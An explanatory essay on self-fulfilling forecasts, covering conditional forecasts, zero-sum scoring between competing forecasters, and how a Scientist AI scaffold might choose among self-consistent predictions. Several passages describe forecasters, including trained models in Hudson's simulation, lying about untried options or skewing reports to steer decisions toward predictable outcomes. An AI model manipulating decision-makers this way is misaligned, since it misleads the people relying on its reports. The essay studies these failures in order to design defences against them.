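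The proof compares two worlds. In one, publishing a probability *p* makes the true chance *p* + 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.99. In the other, it makes the true chance *p* − 0.01, down to a minimum of 0.01. The true chances in the two worlds never differ by more than 0.02 for the same published probability, yet retraining leads to 0.99 in the first and 0.01 in the second. For any fixed amount of data, one can make the 0.01 shift so small that the data do not reliably show which world they came from.

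A smooth reaction function can have several separate self-consistent answers only if its slope exceeds 1 somewhere, as it does at 0.8 in the startup example. Coordination problems with more than one equilibrium are therefore in the range where Mahrous and Di Pietro rule out a general guarantee. This suggests that *f* may be hardest to learn in the cases Heitzig's rule was meant for, though it doesn't contradict his theorems, which take *f* as given.

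Errors in *f* can also bring back the steering the rule was meant to remove. If the founder's true baseline were 0.79, the correct interval would run from 0.10 to 0.79. An oracle that put the baseline at 0.81 would report 0.81 to 0.90. If a wide range now pulls the result towards the true baseline of 0.79, her chance of success would rise to about 0.86. That is inside the reported interval, so nobody could detect the oracle's mistake from the result.

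## Can people decide which self-fulfilling forecast comes true?

Heitzig's rule stops the oracle from choosing among self-consistent forecasts, but it leaves out outcomes that people would not reach from the baseline, such as 95 adopters when the baseline is 10. People could choose instead. The oracle can forecast what would follow from each response, and people then pick a response. Or it can work out which forecasts would come true if published, and people pick one, either directly or through a rule they approved in advance.

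### One forecast for each response

A conditional forecast says what will happen if people respond in a stated way. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a temperature forecast for each of several air pollution scenarios. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (October 2025) that such forecasts can be correct where publishing an ordinary forecast would make it wrong.

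Their example is a simplified Covid epidemic. Policy makers order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above one half therefore prevents an outbreak, and any other forecast makes one certain, so no single number is correct. The forecaster could instead give two numbers, a 100 per cent chance of an outbreak without distancing and a zero per cent chance with it. The policy makers would then choose distancing because its number is lower, and no outbreak would follow. Both numbers would be correct, including the one for going without distancing, which the policy makers rejected.

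This works because the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. Let *A* be the response, *Y* the outcome and do(*F*) the act of publishing the forecast *F*. The outcome is forecast-invariant, given the response, if

P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*).

Once we know what people did, knowing which forecast they read doesn't help us predict the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition determines whether a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. For any diagram of what affects what, such a forecast exists in every situation that fits the diagram if and only if people's response blocks every connection between the forecast and the outcome.

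The condition fails if the Covid forecast frightens people into staying at home without an order. A forecast that an outbreak is certain without distancing may then prevent that outbreak. A hidden common cause can also break the condition. If officials order distancing partly because they have private reports of a dangerous new variant, their order is itself evidence about the epidemic, and the strength of that evidence depends on the forecast they read. Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid forecasters used a simpler remedy, forecasting only a short time ahead, before new measures could have much effect.

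Conditional forecasts, like the separate forecasts for each treatment that Zezulka and Genin recommend, are most useful when one person or body controls the response. For the 100 firms, the forecasts would have to be conditional on what all 85 undecided firms do together, which no single firm can choose.

The list of responses also has to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without specifying the meal. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true. Listing every meal at every restaurant removes most of this influence but makes the list very long. Hudson shows that the diner can still search it quickly by repeatedly splitting it in half, asking what would follow from continuing the search in each half, and keeping the better half. This takes ten comparisons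 for 1,024 options. If a forecaster first predicts which option the diner will choose, a single comparison between that option and all the others is enough.

### A lie about the response nobody takes

Conditional forecasts create a new way to manipulate people, because only the forecast for the chosen response can be checked. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. Option A succeeds half the time and option B a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster gets A chosen and expects a quadratic score of 0.75. A forecaster who says that A succeeds only 20 per cent of the time gets B chosen and expects 0.8125, because B's outcome is easier to predict. The decision-maker never tries A and so cannot discover the lie.

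The same thing can happen in Hudson's intensive care unit, where 90 per cent of one type of patient die without extra care and 20 per cent die with it. The forecaster scores best by reporting a 90 per cent death rate without the care and an even higher rate with it. The staff then withhold the care, and the 90 per cent forecast is exactly right. The forecaster's expected score is 0.91, compared with 0.84 if it reports both rates honestly.

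Boeken and colleagues prove that the classical proper scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, even when the outcome is forecast-invariant. Even the forecast for the chosen response can be wrong when every roughly correct forecast would lead people to a response whose results are hard to predict. The forecaster then scores better by misreporting enough that people choose one with more predictable results.

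They offer two remedies. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse option attractive. In the example with options A and B, suppose success is worth 1 and the accuracy score counts for a fifth as much. The forecaster then gets 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 for honesty and 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125 for lying about A. But this remedy requires someone to put a value on every outcome, and it gives the forecaster a stake in what happens. Hudson adds that the outcome might change what the decision-maker values or can report, which would give a powerful forecaster another way to increase its reward.

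The other remedy is to remove the part of the score that depends on how uncertain the outcome is. If the decision-maker sees the same response tried *n* times and the event happens in a share *p̂* of them, an unbiased estimate of the squared error of a forecast *f* is

(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose the hospital gives extra care to ten similar patients after a forecast of 20 per cent, and three die. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed death rate is 0.01. Subtracting 0.0233 for chance variation gives an estimated squared error of −0.0133. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many groups of patients is the true squared error. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of zero whichever response the staff choose, so has nothing to gain by steering them towards the predictable one. But a forecaster who lies about the response the staff reject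 also expects zero, so the method removes the gain from that lie without punishing it. The method also needs at least two comparable cases for each response, so it can't be used for one-off decisions.

Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can make honest forecasts the forecaster's best strategy for every option by sometimes choosing at random. If an option has a 1 per cent chance of being picked, the score for its forecast counts 100 times as much when it is picked. Hudson objects that this requires people to take every option now and then, however terrible, and to know the exact probability of picking each one.

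### Forecasters that compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and score each against the others. A forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so the scores always add up to zero. With two forecasters, the quadratic score and a true chance *q* for the chosen response, the first one's expected score is

[1 − (*p*₁ − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)] − [1 − (*p*₂ − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)².

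The deduction for uncertainty, *q*(1 − *q*), is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels. Steering people towards a predictable outcome would help both equally, so neither gains from it. A commenter asked whether the forecasters might instead try to make the world less predictable, but that would hurt both equally, so neither would gain from it either.

The decision-maker also needs a suitable way of combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, then takes the option that looks best. Suppose both forecasters in the hospital report that 90 per cent of patients die without extra care and 95 per cent with it. The staff withhold the care, and both forecasters score zero. If one of them switches to the honest figure of 20 per cent for patients who get extra care, the staff give the care and the honest forecaster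 gains 0.75² = 0.5625 at the other's expense, so the shared lie is unstable.

A forecast that exaggerates the merits of a bad option is also unstable. If both forecasters say that only 10 per cent die without extra care, one can correct its figure to 90 per cent. The staff still believe the more favourable forecast and withhold the care, so the honest forecaster gains 0.64.

Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters who all know the true chances, every equilibrium leads the decision-maker to the option they would choose if they knew those chances too. With exactly two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works for most ordinary preferences. An earlier version of the paper extends this to larger groups whose members can cooperate against a dishonest forecaster. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get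 honest conditional forecasts by accident.

Forecasts for rejected options are less reliable. Forecasters have no reason to lie about these options, but their only reason to be accurate is a weak one, which is that a rival could exploit a very large error. If the decision-maker always picked an option on which the forecasters disagree, honesty would in theory be the only equilibrium for every option. But when forecasts contain slight random errors, this amounts to picking an option at random. It is safer to choose at random only among options the decision-maker finds acceptable, which gives forecasters a reason to be honest about all of those.

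Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best given the forecasts. Training deliberately gave the forecasting models credit for their influence on the decision. Without competition, the models became most accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results levelled off earlier and lower than with competition, and the difference was statistically significant.

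In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the credit for influence. Competition between identical forecasts worked about as well as removing the credit. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more forecasters or first trained the models on historical data. But this is a toy setting. Hudson's longer account, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, treats the theorems as the main result because current models behave less like goal-directed agents than the models the method is meant for.

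The main weakness is that the method assumes the forecasters have the same beliefs. Suppose one of the hospital's two forecasters has no information and always forecasts 50 per cent. Its score is 0.75 whatever happens, so it no longer cancels the other's gain from steering the outcome. If the staff average the two forecasts, the better-informed forecaster's expected score is 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09 for an honest forecast and 0.91 − 0.75 = 0.16 for the lie that stops the extra care.

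Hudson suggests using copies of one model, which would share the same beliefs. Each copy must then treat the other's answer as outside its control, because a copy that expected the other always to match it would expect a score of zero whatever it said, and would have no reason to be honest. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that models treat each other's answers this way. Hudson also doubts that any scoring rule can guarantee honesty when forecasters have private information, but conjectures that forecasters who repeatedly publish their forecasts could come to share what they know.

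The theorem also assumes that forecasters can only forecast. One commenter imagines an election that everyone expects Bob to win. A forecaster bribes Bob to withdraw, then predicts that Alice will win. Hudson accepts that zero-sum scoring would reward this, but replies that by default a predictive model can only make predictions.

A commenter on *Conditional prediction with zero-sum training solves self-fulfilling prophecies*, an earlier post about the idea, compares it to "futarchy", the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using markets where people bet on what each policy would lead to. The commenter points out that the market must not subsidise its traders. A subsidy pays traders for improving on a starting forecast, so they might want people to choose an option with a worse starting forecast, which they can improve more.

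### What competition leaves undecided

Competition can also make ordinary forecasts honest, but it doesn't select a good one. In *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson considers several forecasters, one of which publishes its forecast while the others see it and submit theirs in secret. The others can work out what the published forecast *p* will cause, so they report *g*(*p*) exactly. Under the quadratic score, the publisher's expected score is therefore

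−(*p* − *g*(*p*))².

When forecasters compete, every self-consistent forecast scores zero and any other scores less. In the newspaper example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a lone forecaster did best by announcing that a bank run was certain. With competition, that forecast scores about −0.003, while forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all score zero. The newspaper's AI no longer gains by exaggerating, but it has no reason to choose the forecast that makes a run least likely.

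Hudson calls this a second-best solution and warns that the result could still be disastrous, depending on which self-consistent forecast the forecasters settle on. For the 100 firms, forecasts of 10 and 95 both score zero, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than the score.

### Choosing by predicted harm

In the Scientist AI design, the Scaffold chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues require every choice outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. These can include accuracy on the fixed dataset, how closely a forecast matches the predicted result of issuing it, and the Predictor's estimates of harm. For example, the Scaffold may prefer the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted chance of causing a harmful event that people have specified. Consequence-invariant training still keeps such preferences out of the Predictor.

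The outcome then depends on which harm people specify. The table applies the rule to the 100 firms with a baseline of 10 and three possible harms. The chances of a flaw and an earthquake are invented.

| Harm that people specify | Chance after a forecast of 10 | Chance after a forecast of 95 | Forecast the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some firm loses money on the standard | 100% | 0% | 95 |
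| A flaw in the standard stops at least 50 firms at once | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| An earthquake closes the main port | 2% | 2% | Neither |

If the harm is a financial loss, the rule picks 95, because the ten firms with contracts lose 3 each when nobody joins them. If the harm is a widespread breakdown, it picks 10, because a standard that few firms use can't stop many of them. But the rule is based only on the chance of harm, so it leaves out what the firms gain by adopting together. If a breakdown cost 10,000, the extra 0.9 percentage points of risk would cost 90 on average, far less than that gain of 552.5.

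Using the total payoff to break ties would not fix this, because the safety check may already have blocked the better forecast. The check compares the log-odds of the harm, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), with and without the forecast. Raising the chance of a breakdown from 0.1 to 1 per cent raises its log-odds by about 2.3. If the limit on this increase were 1, the Scaffold would withhold the forecast of 95, however much good it might do. To select that forecast, people would have to weigh benefits against harms when they set the limit.

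Bengio and colleagues don't include a measure of benefit in their list of criteria, although they don't present the list as complete. Adding one would make the Scaffold more like an agent that pursues an outcome. They accept some agency in the Scaffold as long as it is explicit and audited, but leave the safety of more agentic systems built around the Predictor for later work. Choosing between two adoption forecasts by total payoff seems fairly safe. But if the Scaffold compared thousands of long answers this way, it would tend to select those whose benefits the Predictor had overestimated.

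Bengio and colleagues also admit that defining harm correctly is very difficult. They write that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs need not be perfect, because it affects only the safety check and the analysis and is never used to train the Predictor. That protects the Predictor from acquiring a bad goal, but people still receive whichever forecast the imperfect definition selects.

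### Choosing the forecast that commits least

Picking the self-consistent forecast that commits least about the future, as Fornasiere and colleagues suggested earlier, avoids such judgements. They don't define commitment precisely, but a natural reading is that they mean the forecast that leaves the most uncertainty about what will happen.

On that reading, the rule favours uncertain outcomes, unlike an ordinary accuracy score, which favours predictable ones. If each undecided firm again has a one-in-ten chance of being unable to adopt the standard, only the high forecast leads to an uncertain number of adopters. The rule therefore selects the high forecast, and the firms gain, but only by luck, since the rule would have selected the low forecast if the low forecast's outcome had been the uncertain one.

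The rule gives a worse result for the bank. It selects the unstable forecast of a 60 per cent chance of a run, while a rule that minimises the chance of a run selects 10 per cent.

A rule that ignores consequences has an advantage when people disagree about what is good. Nobody can adjust a list of harms to get the result they favour, and an auditor only has to check which forecast leaves the most uncertainty. The drawback is that the rule also ignores preferences everyone shares. In the bank example, depositors on all sides would prefer the forecast of 10 per cent.

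### Choosing an outcome that nobody involved would improve

The word "oracle" can also mean a mathematical device that computer programs consult. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes one that can answer questions about programs that consult it. Programs playing a game can use it to predict one another, but more than one set of answers may be consistent, just as more than one public forecast may come true. Scott Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposed choosing among these sets by a criterion based on the interests of those involved.

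*Cooperative Oracles* proposes selecting a consistent set of answers that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other consistent set would make one player better off without making another worse off. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with the probability that the other does. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and a cooperative oracle selects 1, so both cooperate. The oracle can only choose among outcomes that the players' programs allow.

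Applied to the 100 firms with a baseline of 10, this criterion selects 95, because every adopter gains and the five firms that never adopt lose nothing. But the definition must limit whose interests count. For every program with a goal, one can write another with the opposite goal, so if all programs counted, no change could ever be an improvement. *Cooperative Oracles* therefore counts only the players whose choices the game depends on, which excludes, for example, a spectator who hopes that the two prisoners betray each other.

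Excluding outsiders is less attractive when they have something at stake. In the earlier example of the two ferry companies, if the passengers' choices are fixed and only the companies count as players, the criterion selects the higher fare at the passengers' expense.

A tiny change can also turn an outsider into a player. A commenter on a later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series imagines that the spectator must choose which prisoner gets a benefit of one ten-billionth of a unit. Everyone's result now depends on everyone else's choice, so the spectator counts as a player, and mutual betrayal can no longer be ruled out.

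Even with an agreed list of players, several outcomes may meet the criterion. In Schelling's game of heads and tails, one outcome favours player A and the other favours player B, so neither is better for both players. *Cooperative Oracles* leaves each player to specify what it considers fair and calls the problem of defining fairness wide open. Garrabrant later wrote that he did not intend to return to the subject, and pointed readers to another researcher's continuation of the work.

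### The power of whoever chooses

People could also approve each forecast before its release. Hudson's design already works this way for responses, since the decision-maker compares the options each time. The requirement in Bengio and colleagues applies to the criteria, so a person need not approve every answer. Approving each forecast could catch a badly specified harm, for instance if a committee saw that the rule was about to select 10 adopters over 95. But it would be slow and would give the committee a great deal of discretion.

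The committee would control 552.5 of other people's money in that one decision. It would also learn the result before anyone else, so a member could profit by buying shares in a company that sells equipment for the standard. In the ferry example, a committee of shipowners would choose the higher fare, and every forecast it published would be accurate, so an audit of accuracy would find nothing wrong.

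The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues does not cover deliberate misuse by people. Their framework partly addresses it, because one of the harms they suggest specifying is a large concentration of economic or political resources in a single actor. The public could likewise ask for a rule against forecasts that raise fares. But such a rule protects passengers only if they have a say in the criteria or someone else looks after their interests.

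When the dispute is only about who gets the larger share, choosing the forecast at random can limit this power. In Schelling's game, using a public coin toss to decide whether to forecast heads or tails would give each player an average of 2.5. Random choice doesn't help the ferry passengers, because one of the two outcomes is worse for them.

Whoever controls the list of options also has power over the outcome, because people can't choose an outcome they never see. In Hudson's design, the decision-maker writes the list and can make it very detailed. In the Scientist AI design, an error in the Predictor's answers to hypothetical questions can remove a good option before anyone considers it. Reviewers could notice such errors more easily if they saw the rejected options and the predicted result of each.

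If the whole list were published, the firms would read that either 10 or 95 would come true if announced, and each would have to guess what the others will do, much as after a wide set-valued answer. Someone therefore has to announce the chosen forecast.

### When silence is not safe

The Scaffold can also release nothing. Bengio and colleagues assume that this is the cautious choice, but acknowledge that situations where releasing nothing is risky need a separate analysis. The intensive care unit is one such situation, because the patients get no extra care without a forecast. Releasing nothing can also mean losing large benefits. With a baseline of 35, withholding the forecast of 95 would leave the firms 540 worse off.

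Withholding a forecast can also tell people what to expect. Suppose the newspaper usually publishes its estimate of the risk to a bank but withholds it on 90 per cent of dangerous days. Technical faults also keep it from publishing on 1 per cent of ordinary days. If one day in 100 is dangerous, a depositor who finds no estimate should put the chance of danger at about 48 per cent. That may be enough to start the run the newspaper was trying to avoid.

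The design can represent this effect, because the Predictor can forecast what would happen if the Scaffold withheld its answer, just as it can for any published number. If it predicts that silence would cause a run, releasing a forecast of 10 per cent will look safer. The Scaffold would still need a better fallback than silence for cases where every forecast fails the check. Bengio and colleagues say that systems that act need such a fallback, in the form of a conservative default action.

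### Getting people to act on the choice

If only a few firms believe a forecast of 95, the group does worse than it would with no forecast. With a baseline of 10, the group does better only if more than 20 of the 85 undecided firms believe the forecast, and the adopters make a profit only if more than 30 do.

Firms that know someone selected the forecast for its effects may trust it less, since they could reasonably take it as a recommendation or as advertising for the standard. The forecast can still work, though. In Schelling's puzzle about the $16, everyone followed the mediator's suggestion even though they knew someone had chosen it. A firm that understands how the committee chose 95 can see that joining is worthwhile if the others join, and that the others have read the same announcement.

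The Predictor therefore has to forecast how people would respond to a number they know someone selected. If it learned only from people's reactions to forecasts they thought were neutral, it might predict that all 85 firms would follow the forecast when far fewer would. The forecast of 95 would then not be self-consistent, and publishing it could leave the firms worse off than publishing nothing.
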